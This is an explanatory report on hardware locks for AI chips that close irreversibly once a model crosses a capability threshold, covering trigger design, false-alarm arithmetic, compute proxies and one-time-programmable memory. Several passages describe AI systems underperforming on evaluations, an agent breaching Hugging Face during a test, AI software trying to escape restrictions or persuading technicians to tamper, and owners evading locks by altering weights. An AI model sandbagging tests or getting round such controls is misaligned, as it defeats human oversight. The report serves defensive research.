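# Hardware locks on AI safeguards that close at a capability threshold and that software cannot reopen

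## What the lock is and what it is meant to prevent

A hardware lock on an AI safeguard is a restriction that a computer records in its hardware and only a physical change to the hardware can lift. A safeguard is any measure that limits what an AI system can do, or who can use it and for what. Most safeguards today are software, and the people who switched them on can usually switch them off from a keyboard. The lock would remove that option once an AI system had shown a dangerous level of ability.

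Suppose a company runs a new language model on a server with eight AI chips, which are processors for training or running large AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. The server runs without restriction for months, until an evaluation finds that the model can guide an untrained person through producing a dangerous virus. A signal then puts the server into a restricted state, in which it might still answer queries, but at an eighth of its former speed and with no link to the servers around it. The administrator's password cannot lift the restriction, whether she enters it or someone who has stolen it does. Reinstalling the operating system or installing an update from the chip's manufacturer doesn't work either. Someone has to open the machine and replace or alter a part.

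As far as published work shows, no one has built such a server. The full scheme is a design that combines separately developed parts: security chips whose state can only move forward, proposals for controlling AI chips, and older devices that lock permanently. Some of these parts are working hardware, some have run only in simulation, and some exist only on paper, so the strength of any claim about the lock depends on which part it concerns.

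### The lock as a state machine

Engineers would describe the server as a state machine, a list of the states a device can be in and the moves it allows between them. The simplest lock has two states, open and restricted. Moving from open to restricted requires a trigger, which is a signal to the hardware that the AI system has crossed a capability threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines such thresholds as capability levels at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have.

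The move is a one-way transition: the device can make it and no command can reverse it. Write δ(s, c) for the state that follows when a device in state s receives command c. The lock then requires

δ(restricted, c) = restricted, for every command c,

whoever sends the command and whatever password or key comes with it. The way back runs through a physical act, such as swapping a component, which software cannot perform. A design may also demand the consent of an authoriser, the person, company or body that holds the keys to approve unlocking.

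The equation leaves out enforcement. A chip could satisfy it by recording "restricted" in its memory while still running at full speed, which would protect nobody. The lock therefore also needs circuitry that cuts the chip's speed, memory or connections for as long as the record remains.

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, already contains the one-way part of such a lock. It records the chip's life-cycle state in one-time-programmable memory, where each bit can change once and never change back. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* has a table of the permitted moves between states. A chip that has moved from state A to state B can go on to C if the table allows it, but can never return to A. Debugging is off in normal production use. If a customer returns a chip for diagnosis, the maker can turn debugging back on with a secret value unique to that chip, but the hardware first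 erases the owner's stored data, and the chip can never return to production. To rule out re-enabling debugging, the maker can put the chip in an alternative production state, PROD_END, from which the table allows no move to debugging. If a fault or an attack leaves a pattern in memory that matches no listed state, the chip stops working. Designers of a lock on an AI chip would also have to decide whether a damaged record counts as open or restricted.

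According to OpenTitan's *Life Cycle Controller Technical Specification*, this controller has gone to manufacture in a chip named Earl Grey, so the one-way record has moved beyond the design stage. However, the controller guards factory testing and debugging. It does not respond to an AI model's abilities, and it offers no physical way to return to an earlier state.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

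A hardware lock is irreversible in the sense that software cannot undo it. A person with tools, access and, where the design requires it, the authoriser's consent still can. People who write about secure hardware also use "irreversible" for two variants of the lock that offer stronger or different guarantees.

One variant is a chip whose lock nobody can remove without destroying the chip. The start-up Earendil is working on "instant, irreversible hardware destruction upon tampering attempts", according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay on hardware security for AI. The other is a ratchet, a set of rules that can be tightened but never loosened. Ratchets can differ in who, if anyone, can overrule them.

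All three meanings appear in one published design. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor (a layer that runs other software and supervises it) for containing a dangerous AI model at six levels of isolation. The lower levels restrict or cut the model's inputs and outputs. Level four powers down the machine and disconnects its cables, reversibly. Level five, "decapitation", damages the cables so that someone has to replace them by hand. Level six destroys the whole installation by fire, flood or electromagnetic pulse. The supervising software can only move the machine to a stricter level. Five of seven human administrators must agree to relax the level, but three can tighten it.

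Level five in *Guillotine* is the closest published design to the hardware lock, but a misbehaviour detector triggers it, rather than a capability threshold. It also takes the machine completely out of service, whereas a locked server might continue doing limited work. Because it damages only a cable, which any technician with a spare can replace, the protection depends on who can enter the room. *Guillotine* is a workshop paper and does not report a built machine.

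### Why put a safeguard in hardware

An administrator who can install a content filter can also uninstall it, and anyone who steals the administrator's credentials can do the same. The AI system behind the filter may be able to as well. In a Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) writes that software safeguards operate in the same layer as the models they constrain, and that a capable enough adversary in that layer can get around them.

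AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, make this worse. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, point out that an agent is only useful if its user grants it broad privileges, which it could also misuse. Ordinary access control assumes that a person is accountable for every process, but an agent may do something its honest user did not want while still holding every permission that user gave it.

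Some evidence suggests that this is more than a thought experiment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation. Because the agent was following instructions to hack, the case is better evidence of its ability than of its intent.

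For the purposes of the lock, firmware that can be updated counts as software, because a later update can remove a safeguard that an earlier one installed. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its security functions. It stays on the device when the power is off, as *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards agency NIST, explains. On many devices nobody ever changes it, but manufacturers can update it on AI chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes using firmware updates to put early controls on exported chips.

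The root of trust sits below the firmware and is the part of a chip whose correctness all its other security checks assume. According to NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016), many roots of trust are hardware so that malware cannot tamper with them. The lock belongs at this level. The drawback is that nothing underneath checks the root of trust, and the manufacturer cannot remotely repair a circuit that malware cannot alter.

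### Three mechanisms that resemble the lock

Governments and engineers already use or propose other hardware limits on AI, and it is easy to take one of them for a lock.

| Mechanism | When the limit begins | What lifts it | If no message reaches the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control performance cap | At manufacture | Nothing; the buyer needs another chip | The limit stays |
| Remote off-switch | On command | Another command | The chip keeps running |
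| Expiring licence | When the licence runs out | A new licence | The chip slows down or stops |
| Hardware lock | When the trigger arrives | A physical change | An open chip stays open; a restricted one stays restricted |

US export controls cap the processing performance of chips that companies may sell to certain regions. The cap does not change with events, and Ma and Forzani object that it does not help someone who wants to run frontier AI at full speed and slow it only when needed.

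An off-switch has a different purpose from the lock. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) says that kill switches let an organisation quickly stop a process that seems to be contributing to an ongoing harmful event. The operator will normally want to start again when the event is over. Forzani's thesis design allows this, because a trusted outside monitor sends an authenticated signal that turns the restriction on or off. Forzani tested the logic in chip-design code for two GPU designs. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Broadband Breakfast reported as still in committee in late November 2026, would let the US Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. The lock instead responds to a finding about what a system could do, possibly before any incident, and that finding still applies after an incident ends.

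A licence is a cryptographically signed permission that lets a chip work for a limited time or amount of use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) builds an "off-switch" from licences, on the grounds that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. A licensed chip stops unless it receives a new licence. The basic hardware lock lacks this protection, because an open chip stays open if someone keeps the trigger from reaching it. A designer could combine the two by making a missing licence the trigger, but a lost network connection might then permanently lock a machine whose operator had done nothing wrong.

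### Whom the lock has to hold against

What the lock can promise depends on who is trying to get round it.

The mildest opponent is the machine's own owner, acting carelessly or under pressure. A company that has restricted its server may learn days later that a rival has released a better model. If the safeguard is software, one executive and one engineer can reverse the decision in an afternoon and tell nobody. With the lock, they have to send someone to the machine, use up a part and perhaps ask an authoriser, which delays the reversal and leaves evidence of it. The lock does not stop the owner from copying the model to a server without one. There will be plenty of such servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) anticipates that data-centre AI chips older than any such mechanism will stay in operation for a substantial transition period.

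The lock stops a thief who has only a stolen password. It is weaker against one who takes the machine and has the tools and time to work on it, because manufacturers do not typically design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden it adequately. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend, and the stated aim is to keep such a project from using 10,000 chips or more. An attacker who unlocked a few chips in a laboratory would not defeat that aim.

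A state may hold the chips in its own buildings, work on them openly and employ people who helped to design or make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical attack, potentially by states, among the problems that still need research. The lock can probably be relied on only to make it more expensive for such a state to attack each chip.

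The strongest claim for the lock is that it holds against an AI system that has access only to software. Ma and Forzani assume an AI that can execute any code, rewrite its own programs and interact with the operating system, but cannot alter the circuits on the chip. If the circuits expose no command that lifts the restriction, software cannot lift it. This is an assumption of their threat model, and their simulations of slowed-down chips do not test it. It also leaves out the possibility that an AI system might persuade a technician to tamper with the hardware. To guard against this, Mickens and colleagues require the five votes out of seven and regular human inspection of the hardware.

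### Young's argument for physical bounds

The case for hardware so far has rested on the risk that someone or something will change the software. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues for physical limits on grounds that would apply even if the software were never changed.

One reason is computational. An AI system should check that it has understood its rules before it follows them. Young's *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) models this check as a search for a reading of ambiguous terms that satisfies every constraint at once. The paper proves the problem NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into it. Each true-or-false variable becomes a term with two possible meanings, and each clause becomes a constraint on those meanings. A method that solved every case of the check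 quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. A system that answers at once about a complicated set of rules must therefore be taking shortcuts. The paper acknowledges that its result concerns the worst case. Programmers routinely solve large NP-complete problems that happen to be easy, so the proof does not show that shortcuts usually fail.

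The other ground is informational. Let O stand for what really counts as harm from case to case and I for the system's written or learned specification of it. H(O) is the entropy of O, a measure of how much there is to know about it, and I(O; I) is the part of this that the specification captures. Young's claim is that

I(O; I) < H(O)

whenever the concept is ambiguous or depends on context. Since I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I), the inequality is strict exactly when some uncertainty about harm remains for a reader who knows the whole specification. Young derives that remainder from the premise that harm is external to the system. The premise carries most of the weight: someone who thinks a good enough specification could settle every case will reject it, and the inequality does not give the size of the gap.

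Young concludes that engineers should also limit what a machine can do, regardless of what its software has understood. The model is a circuit breaker, which trips on current regardless of any argument against tripping. Software would still work out what the machine "should" do, while hardware would determine what it "can't" do. Young proposes limits on the speed, force and reach of robots and other embodied systems, but the paper sets out a research agenda and presents no built device. Young does not extend the proposal to data-centre servers, where the limits would have to apply to operations per second and network links instead.

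The comparison with a circuit breaker also fails when it comes to the trigger. A strip of metal can respond to current, but no component responds to a model's ability to help someone make a virus, so a person or a program has to judge it. That judgement brings back the questions of interpretation that Young wanted the physical layer to avoid.

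## How crossing a capability threshold becomes a signal the hardware can use

AI chips already keep detailed counts of their own work. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, for example, has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic on its links to other chips, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. None of these counters measures what a model can do. A chip performs the same multiplications, on different numbers, whether the model is explaining to a student how a virus infects a cell or to a terrorist how to make it infect more cells. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose one of the more ambitious control devices for AI chips, but they acknowledge that a chip cannot observe malicious intent. They add that many safety properties still lack definitions precise enough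 for a device to check them while someone is trying to fool it.

A trigger therefore needs either a judgement that someone makes outside the chip and sends to it, or a quantity the chip can measure that tends to rise with capability.

### Signing the result of an evaluation

Suppose an evaluator tests a model and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. The evaluator might be a government institute, a hired laboratory or the developer's own staff. To tie the verdict to this model and no other, the evaluator computes a fingerprint h(W) by putting the model's weights W, the numbers it learned in training, through a hash function. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same one. The message for the chip is then

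m = (h(W), verdict, test version, date),

and the evaluator signs it with a secret key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. When someone loads a model, the chip computes the fingerprint itself, compares it with the one in m and checks the signature. If both are in order and the verdict is "crossed", the chip makes the one-way transition.

Testing a model produces a one-bit verdict attached to a single file. That attachment is the weak point, because any change to the model gives it a new fingerprint and leaves it without a verdict. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. If the chip runs models that have no verdict, an owner can escape the lock by altering one weight. If it refuses them, the evaluator has to sign every intermediate version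 of a model in training. A missing verdict should at most cause a hold, a temporary refusal that ends when the verdict arrives. Otherwise, an engineer could lock the machine permanently by saving a new version.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose running the capability test on the device itself, using a second, "guarantee" processor that sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and handles all the chip's data. This processor could run a standard evaluation at regular intervals during training, and block further training if the model scored above a threshold or if someone had skipped the test. The developer would not see the questions, which makes it harder to train a model to fail them, and the evaluator would not see the model. Petrie and colleagues report that a prototype of this two-way secrecy already exists on current security hardware. The block on training is still a proposal,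 and it would not be a one-way transition, because an authorised update could change the rule behind it. The H100's protected mode can in principle prove that a particular evaluation ran and gave a particular result, but Ansari notes that it did not yet work across several chips at once, and the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands.

A model may also score below its real ability, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges for GPT-6 Astra. The lock would then stay open, even though the signature on the score is genuine. A high score is better evidence than a low one, because a model that produces a working attack on a computer has shown that it can. A careful design would let a high score close the lock but would not accept a low score alone as proof that a powerful model can run unrestricted.

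### What developers' thresholds looked like in 2026

A signed verdict is only as definite as the decision behind it, and two decisions from 2026 give an idea of how definite such decisions are. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

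On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI tightened network and tool access and paused internal uses of the model that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the firm finding 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

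This evidence shows a person why OpenAI reached its conclusion, but it would be much harder to write the rule that a chip should have applied. The perfect benchmark score was the easiest result for a machine to read, but OpenAI trusted it least. The ExploitBench results reflect a special access level for defensive security work, not the version most customers get, so a signed verdict would have to specify the configuration as well as the weights. The designer of a lock would also have to choose between the two dates. Locking on 7 August would have restricted the machines more than three weeks earlier, on a suspicion that further tests might have dispelled. OpenAI could act on that suspicion because all the steps it took were reversible.

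Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, according to a web summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its strongest model at the time had not crossed CB-2, though it found the question much less clear than before. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, released the month before. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic again assumed CB-1 capabilities and used the same protections as for Opus 5.

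These findings would be awkward to encode. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic has reworded CB-2, a change the company calls a clarification. The older text concerned help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the newer text concerns whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. A verdict signed under one wording may not hold under the other, which is a reason to include the test version in m. *Section 2* of the same web summary notes that in February 2026 Anthropic also moved away from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall assessments of risk, whereas a one-way transition needs a yes or a no.

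The evidence behind a verdict can also be weak. When Anthropic assessed the autonomy of Claude Opus 4.6, the tests meant to rule the threshold out could no longer do so. In one experimental setup, the model sped up a task 427-fold, exceeding the test's 100-fold limit. A forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, argues that the finding then rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Signing such a finding would protect it from forgery on its way to the chip but would not make it more accurate.

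Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes using a one-way change in a chip to enforce the restrictions that follow when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, which it did in 91.5% of the company's attempts to trick it. OpenAI also added classifiers, monitored the model's reasoning and limited access to its advanced cyber abilities. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers that cut a whole training cluster off from the internet. The network barriers come closest to a hardware restriction, but OpenAI does not say that its own staff would be unable to undo them. Anthropic's measures for CB-1 are classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and protection against theft of the weights.

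Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes a single new model in two forms. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, which is for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. If the safeguards sit outside the weights, both forms have the same fingerprint, and a chip that checks only the fingerprint would have to lock both or neither.

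### False alarms add up

A reversible safeguard can be worth having even if it is wrong fairly often. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue. A one-way transition allows no such review, so each additional test raises the chance of a permanent mistake.

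Take a model that is safely below the threshold. An evaluator tests it once a month for two years, and each test has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting that the model has crossed. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.38.

A machine that should never have locked therefore has a more than one-in-three chance of locking within two years, and each false lock requires at least a technician's visit and a part. If the verdict applies to every server running the model, they all lock together. The 2% is an assumption for this example. Real rates are hard to find. Even for the simpler task of detecting AI training from power consumption, Ansari found no published study of how often the method gives a false alarm.

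Requiring two independent tests to agree changes the result a great deal. The chance that both are wrong in the same month is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and over 24 months

1 − 0.9996²⁴ ≈ 0.01.

Requiring both tests to detect a crossing makes the lock miss more real ones. If each test independently catches 90% of crossings, both catch only 81%. When a miss happens by chance, next month's tests will probably catch the crossing, but repeating the tests helps little with a model that reliably scores too low.

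The calculation also depends heavily on the two confirmations being independent. Two laboratories that use the same questions, or the same AI system to grade the answers, will often make the same mistake. If a shared flaw makes both report a crossing in 1% of months, the chance of a false lock over two years rises back to at least 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. The second confirmation should therefore come from a different kind of test, as when OpenAI followed its benchmarks with expert-led attacks on real software. It should also be signed with a different key, so that a thief would need to steal both keys.

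### Counting operations instead

With a measurable proxy for capability, the lock would not need an evaluator to trigger it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer to count the arithmetic operations in a training run, because the count is objective and available before the dangerous model exists, whereas tests for dangerous abilities can find only the dangers that the testers thought of. They propose tamper-proof hardware that halts a run when it reaches a cap on operations.

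The operation count has to be per training run, not per chip. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they reach 10²⁶ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, and each chip has then performed 10²². A lifetime cap of 10²² operations per chip would stop that run, but it would also stop a chip that had spent 116 days forecasting the weather at the same rate.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose counting the operations in a training run with signed receipts, which record how many operations went into each intermediate result. If three chips contribute X, Y and Z operations to a result, its receipt gives the total X + Y + Z, and the next processor to work on it adds its own share. The finished model's receipt therefore counts all the operations since its random starting weights. A guarantee processor can block the operation that would take the total over the limit,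 and it can prove that a model stayed below the limit without revealing how the developer built it. The method has to avoid counting the same work twice. It must also stop developers from disguising computation as training data, which Petrie and colleagues consider an open but probably solvable problem.

Working hardware for this does not exist yet. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the readiness of compute threshold definitions as high, capability threshold definitions as medium, and monitoring through special hardware as low, meaning that it lacks even functional prototypes. Using the H100's existing counters would be cheaper, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent.

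A correct total can still be a poor guide to ability. Ansari lists four ways round a compute threshold that earlier researchers identified:

- A developer can improve a finished model with a further run that is itself below the limit.
- A small model can learn from the outputs of a large one.
- A developer can train a model below the limit and enlarge it afterwards.
- The extra computation can go into answering questions, after training is over.

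Receipts that follow a model through its whole history would help with the first and third of these, but only if every step runs on guarded chips. Once the weights leave those chips, anyone who has them can train them further on ordinary chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe another gap, in which a developer trains several networks separately, each under the limit, and then sends each question to the network best suited to it. They expect such a system to perform worse than one large network, and suggest setting limits conservatively to allow for this workaround.

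### Why a fixed limit ages

Any fixed number also loses its meaning over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose a dangerous ability costs C₀ operations today and better algorithms divide the cost by r each year. After t years it costs

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ.

A manufacturer sets a limit of 10²⁶ operations in hardware because that is what the ability takes now. With r = 3, the same ability needs 10²⁶/27 operations after three years, about 3.7 × 10²⁴. With r = 6, it needs 10²⁶/216, about 4.6 × 10²³. Either run would be far below the limit. The number of operations needed would fall below 10²⁵, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, after roughly 25 months at the slower rate and 15 at the faster one.

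No chart gives the right value of r. The price of running a trained model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. These figures are not estimates of r, because they cover using models rather than training them and also reflect cheaper chips. But they suggest that the rate of progress varies greatly between abilities, so a limit that works tolerably well for general ability could fail much sooner for a particular one.

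Ansari gives a doubling time of about six months for the compute used in the largest training runs, which would mean a 64-fold increase over three years. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would then apply to every leading developer's ordinary work, but not to a dangerous model trained with less compute.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts track a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit whenever a model reached a given level with less computation than its predecessors needed. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not specify which tests to use, but they recommend a large safety margin. The limit is a proxy meant to replace capability evaluations, but the panel would still need evaluations to calibrate it.

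If the manufacturer fixes a hardware lock's limit permanently in the chip, nobody can lower it later. If an update can change the limit, whoever controls updates can keep the lock from closing by raising the limit before it is reached. The ratchet described earlier avoids both problems because the chip accepts a signed update only if it lowers the limit. But a panel that lowered the limit too far could then correct its mistake only by having someone alter the hardware.

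### Cluster size and prediction error

A chip can also measure how many other chips it is working with and how fast data moves between them. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used this kind of proxy when it required reports on clusters with fast internal networks that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days, so its size gives a warning before the operation count reaches that level. A hardware version would let a chip communicate at full speed only with an approved group of other chips. One proposal Ansari describes would limit traffic with chips outside the group to 1 gigabyte a second.

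Cluster size works as a signal only if training needs fast connections, and that is becoming less true. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari. Cluster size is also of little use for judging models that already exist. The eight-chip server imagined at the start would be too small to trip any sensible cluster limit, however dangerous its model.

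A newer candidate is closer to ability itself. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), its logarithm is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower L means better prediction. On text from OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports. Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. This range is an extrapolation and not his proposed limit, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*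 (2026), and he does not claim to know what the abilities will be.

Pachocki proposes commitments between companies, and his proposal does not involve chips. In principle, though, a guarantee processor could compute L from a secret text and the model's own output, without an expert to grade the answers. It would have to read the model's raw probabilities, because an owner could otherwise blur them to worsen the score without making the model less capable. Pachocki points out that developers use different texts, and that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. In an essay covered by People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI's leaders have since suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set a series of thresholds.

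The most workable trigger probably combines a proxy for capability with evaluations. When a run's operation count, cluster size or perplexity reached a set level, the chip would put the run on a reversible hold until it had been evaluated. The one-way transition would require two signed verdicts from different kinds of test. A false alarm from the proxy would then delay the run but leave the machine usable, so the limit could be set low enough to allow for some years of better algorithms. Someone would still have to choose the evaluators and decide what happens if they disagree. Petrie's paper on off-switches details how a chip should check a licence but treats the decision to grant one as out of scope.

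## How a chip records a change that cannot be undone

After the chip checks the signed verdicts, it has to record the result where no later command can alter it. One-time-programmable memory is suitable because it stores each bit as physical damage. Flash memory, which holds the files on a phone, is unsuitable because it stores each bit as trapped electric charge, and the circuit that adds the charge can also remove it. OpenTitan keeps a chip's life-cycle state in one-time-programmable memory, but it uses flash to record whether the chip currently has an owner, because owners change.

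### Fuses, antifuses and mask ROM

A fuse records a change through damage that breaks a connection. In *Blowing of Polysilicon Fuses*, Lee, Fowler and colleagues (2011) examined a type of fuse that stores calibration settings in precision analogue circuits. Each fuse is a strip of polycrystalline silicon and tungsten silicide, a metallic compound, surrounded by insulating silica. The smallest was 0.3 micrometres wide and 1.5 micrometres long.

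When a circuit applies 4.8 volts across that strip, the current melts the strip, parts of its contacts and some nearby silica. The current then drives the molten conductor towards one end, an effect called electromigration. Molten silica moves the other way and pinches the strip until it ruptures. An electron microscope image of a blown fuse shows a hole and a layer of silica in the gap. This sequence is a proposed explanation, but a simple model based on it reproduces the currents measured in three tests at 4.8 to 6 volts.

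The model's heat equation explains how a chip can read a fuse without blowing it:

vC · dT/dt = I²R − ks(T − T₀)/d

The left side is the heat that builds up in a strip of volume v and heat capacity C. On the right, I²R is the heating from a current I through the resistance R. The other term is the heat that escapes through the silica, which depends on the silica's conductivity k, the strip's surface s, the distance d and how much hotter the strip is than its surroundings. With the paper's values for the smallest fuse, about 36 milliwatts escape at 2,300 kelvin, the normal melting point of tungsten silicide, so the heating has to exceed that. The heating grows with the square of the voltage, so a reading at a tenth of the programming voltage produces about a hundredth of the heat, if the resistance is the same.

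Unlike a fuse, an antifuse gains a connection when it is damaged. The cell is a transistor with a thin layer of oxide insulating its gate, the electrode that controls it. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes a commercial cell in which a controlled voltage irreversibly breaks down this oxide. The change is easy to measure. In *Implementation and Analysis of Stable PUFs Using Gate Oxide Breakdown* (2018), a noticeable breakdown means a hundredfold rise in leakage current, and a 20% rise is still far from one. Fuses and antifuses both need a higher voltage than ordinary logic, and extra circuitry to supply it.

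Lee and colleagues do not report how often a fuse fails to blow. A designer should assume that a few cells out of many millions will fail. The chip therefore has to read back what it writes, and the record has to tolerate a wrong bit.

Mask ROM is a third kind of permanent memory, in which the chip's wiring fixes every bit at manufacture. It therefore cannot record a later event, such as a model crossing a threshold, but it suits data that should be the same on every chip. Petrie would use it for the public key that checks licences, because a key written into antifuses after manufacture could be misconfigured by accident or on purpose. In a hardware lock, mask ROM could hold the key used to check the evaluators' verdicts, while fuses or antifuses record the lock's state.

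### The rule that makes a transition one-way

Write 0 for an untouched cell and 1 for a programmed one. Since a cell can go from 0 to 1 and never back, a record w can become w′ only if w′ keeps every 1 that w already has. In symbols,

w AND w′ = w,

where AND compares the two words cell by cell and gives 1 only where both have a 1.

Take a lock with eight cells and three states:

- 00000000: open
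- 00001111: restricted
- 11111111: sealed, a stricter state in which the chip does no work at all

An open chip becomes restricted when the controller programs the last four cells. Programming the other four seals the chip. Reopening a restricted chip would require changing four cells from 1 to 0. No voltage the chip can apply can repair a burned-out strip or a punctured oxide to make that change, even if an attacker has taken over the controller.

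The record can't be reversed, but whoever controls the programming circuit can always advance it, so an attacker who can't unlock a chip might still be able to lock it permanently.

A difference of one cell would satisfy the rule, but a single misread would then turn "restricted" into "open". With a difference of four cells, one misread bit gives a word such as 00000111, which differs from "restricted" in one bit and from "open" in three, so the chip can detect the error. If each cell independently misreads once in a million readings, all four misread together once in 10²⁴. As with the evaluators' false alarms, independence is a strong assumption, because a dip in the supply voltage may affect all four cells at once.

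Eight cells can hold 256 different words, of which 253 match no state. The chip should apply the restrictions to every word except the exact word for open. Treating unreadable records as open would prevent a faulty cell from stopping an honest customer's work, but it would also let an attacker escape the lock by cutting the power while the chip is moving from open to restricted. If only two cells have changed by then, the record is 00000011. The chip can complete the change at the next start, because the rule allows moving from 00000011 to 00001111. A record of 00000001 is harder to judge, since it might be an interrupted write or one defective cell. The chip could stay on a temporary hold until someone finds out which.

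Another way to detect interference is to store each bit beside its complement, so a logical 0 occupies two cells that read 01 and a logical 1 occupies two that read 10. If a disturbance makes both cells read the same, the chip can detect the error at once. A written pair cannot be changed, however, because switching between 01 and 10 would require a cell to return to 0. Any later change to the record therefore needs fresh cells. Complements suit a value that never changes, such as a key, but not a state that has to advance.

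Plain repetition does not have this problem, because programming the same extra cells in every copy only adds ones. For example, the RP2350 microcontroller records one of its access restrictions as three copies of the same byte, according to *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026), a paper on attacking the chip.

### OpenTitan's life-cycle record

OpenTitan's security chip uses the same rule on a larger scale. Its life-cycle record has 20 words of 16 bits, each with six further bits for error correction. The error-correction bits depend on the data, so when the data changes, some would normally change from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0. But they are also stored in one-time-programmable cells, which can only change from 0 to 1. The designers therefore have to find values for which both the data and the error-correction bits gain ones and lose none. A script published by the open-source project Open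 Secura searches for such values by drawing words at random. It keeps a successor only if it can be written over the earlier word and differs from every existing word in enough places.

According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, each word can hold one of six values, in the order

0 → A → B → K → L → ONE,

and each value keeps all the ones of the value before it and adds four more. A word can skip ahead but cannot go back. Five of the 20 words distinguish the states that a finished chip can be in:

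| State | Word 0 | Word 4 | Word 8 | Word 12 | Word 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEV (software development) | B | B | K | A | B |
| PROD (normal use) | B | A | B | B | B |
| PROD_END (normal use, no return to debugging) | A | A | B | L | L |
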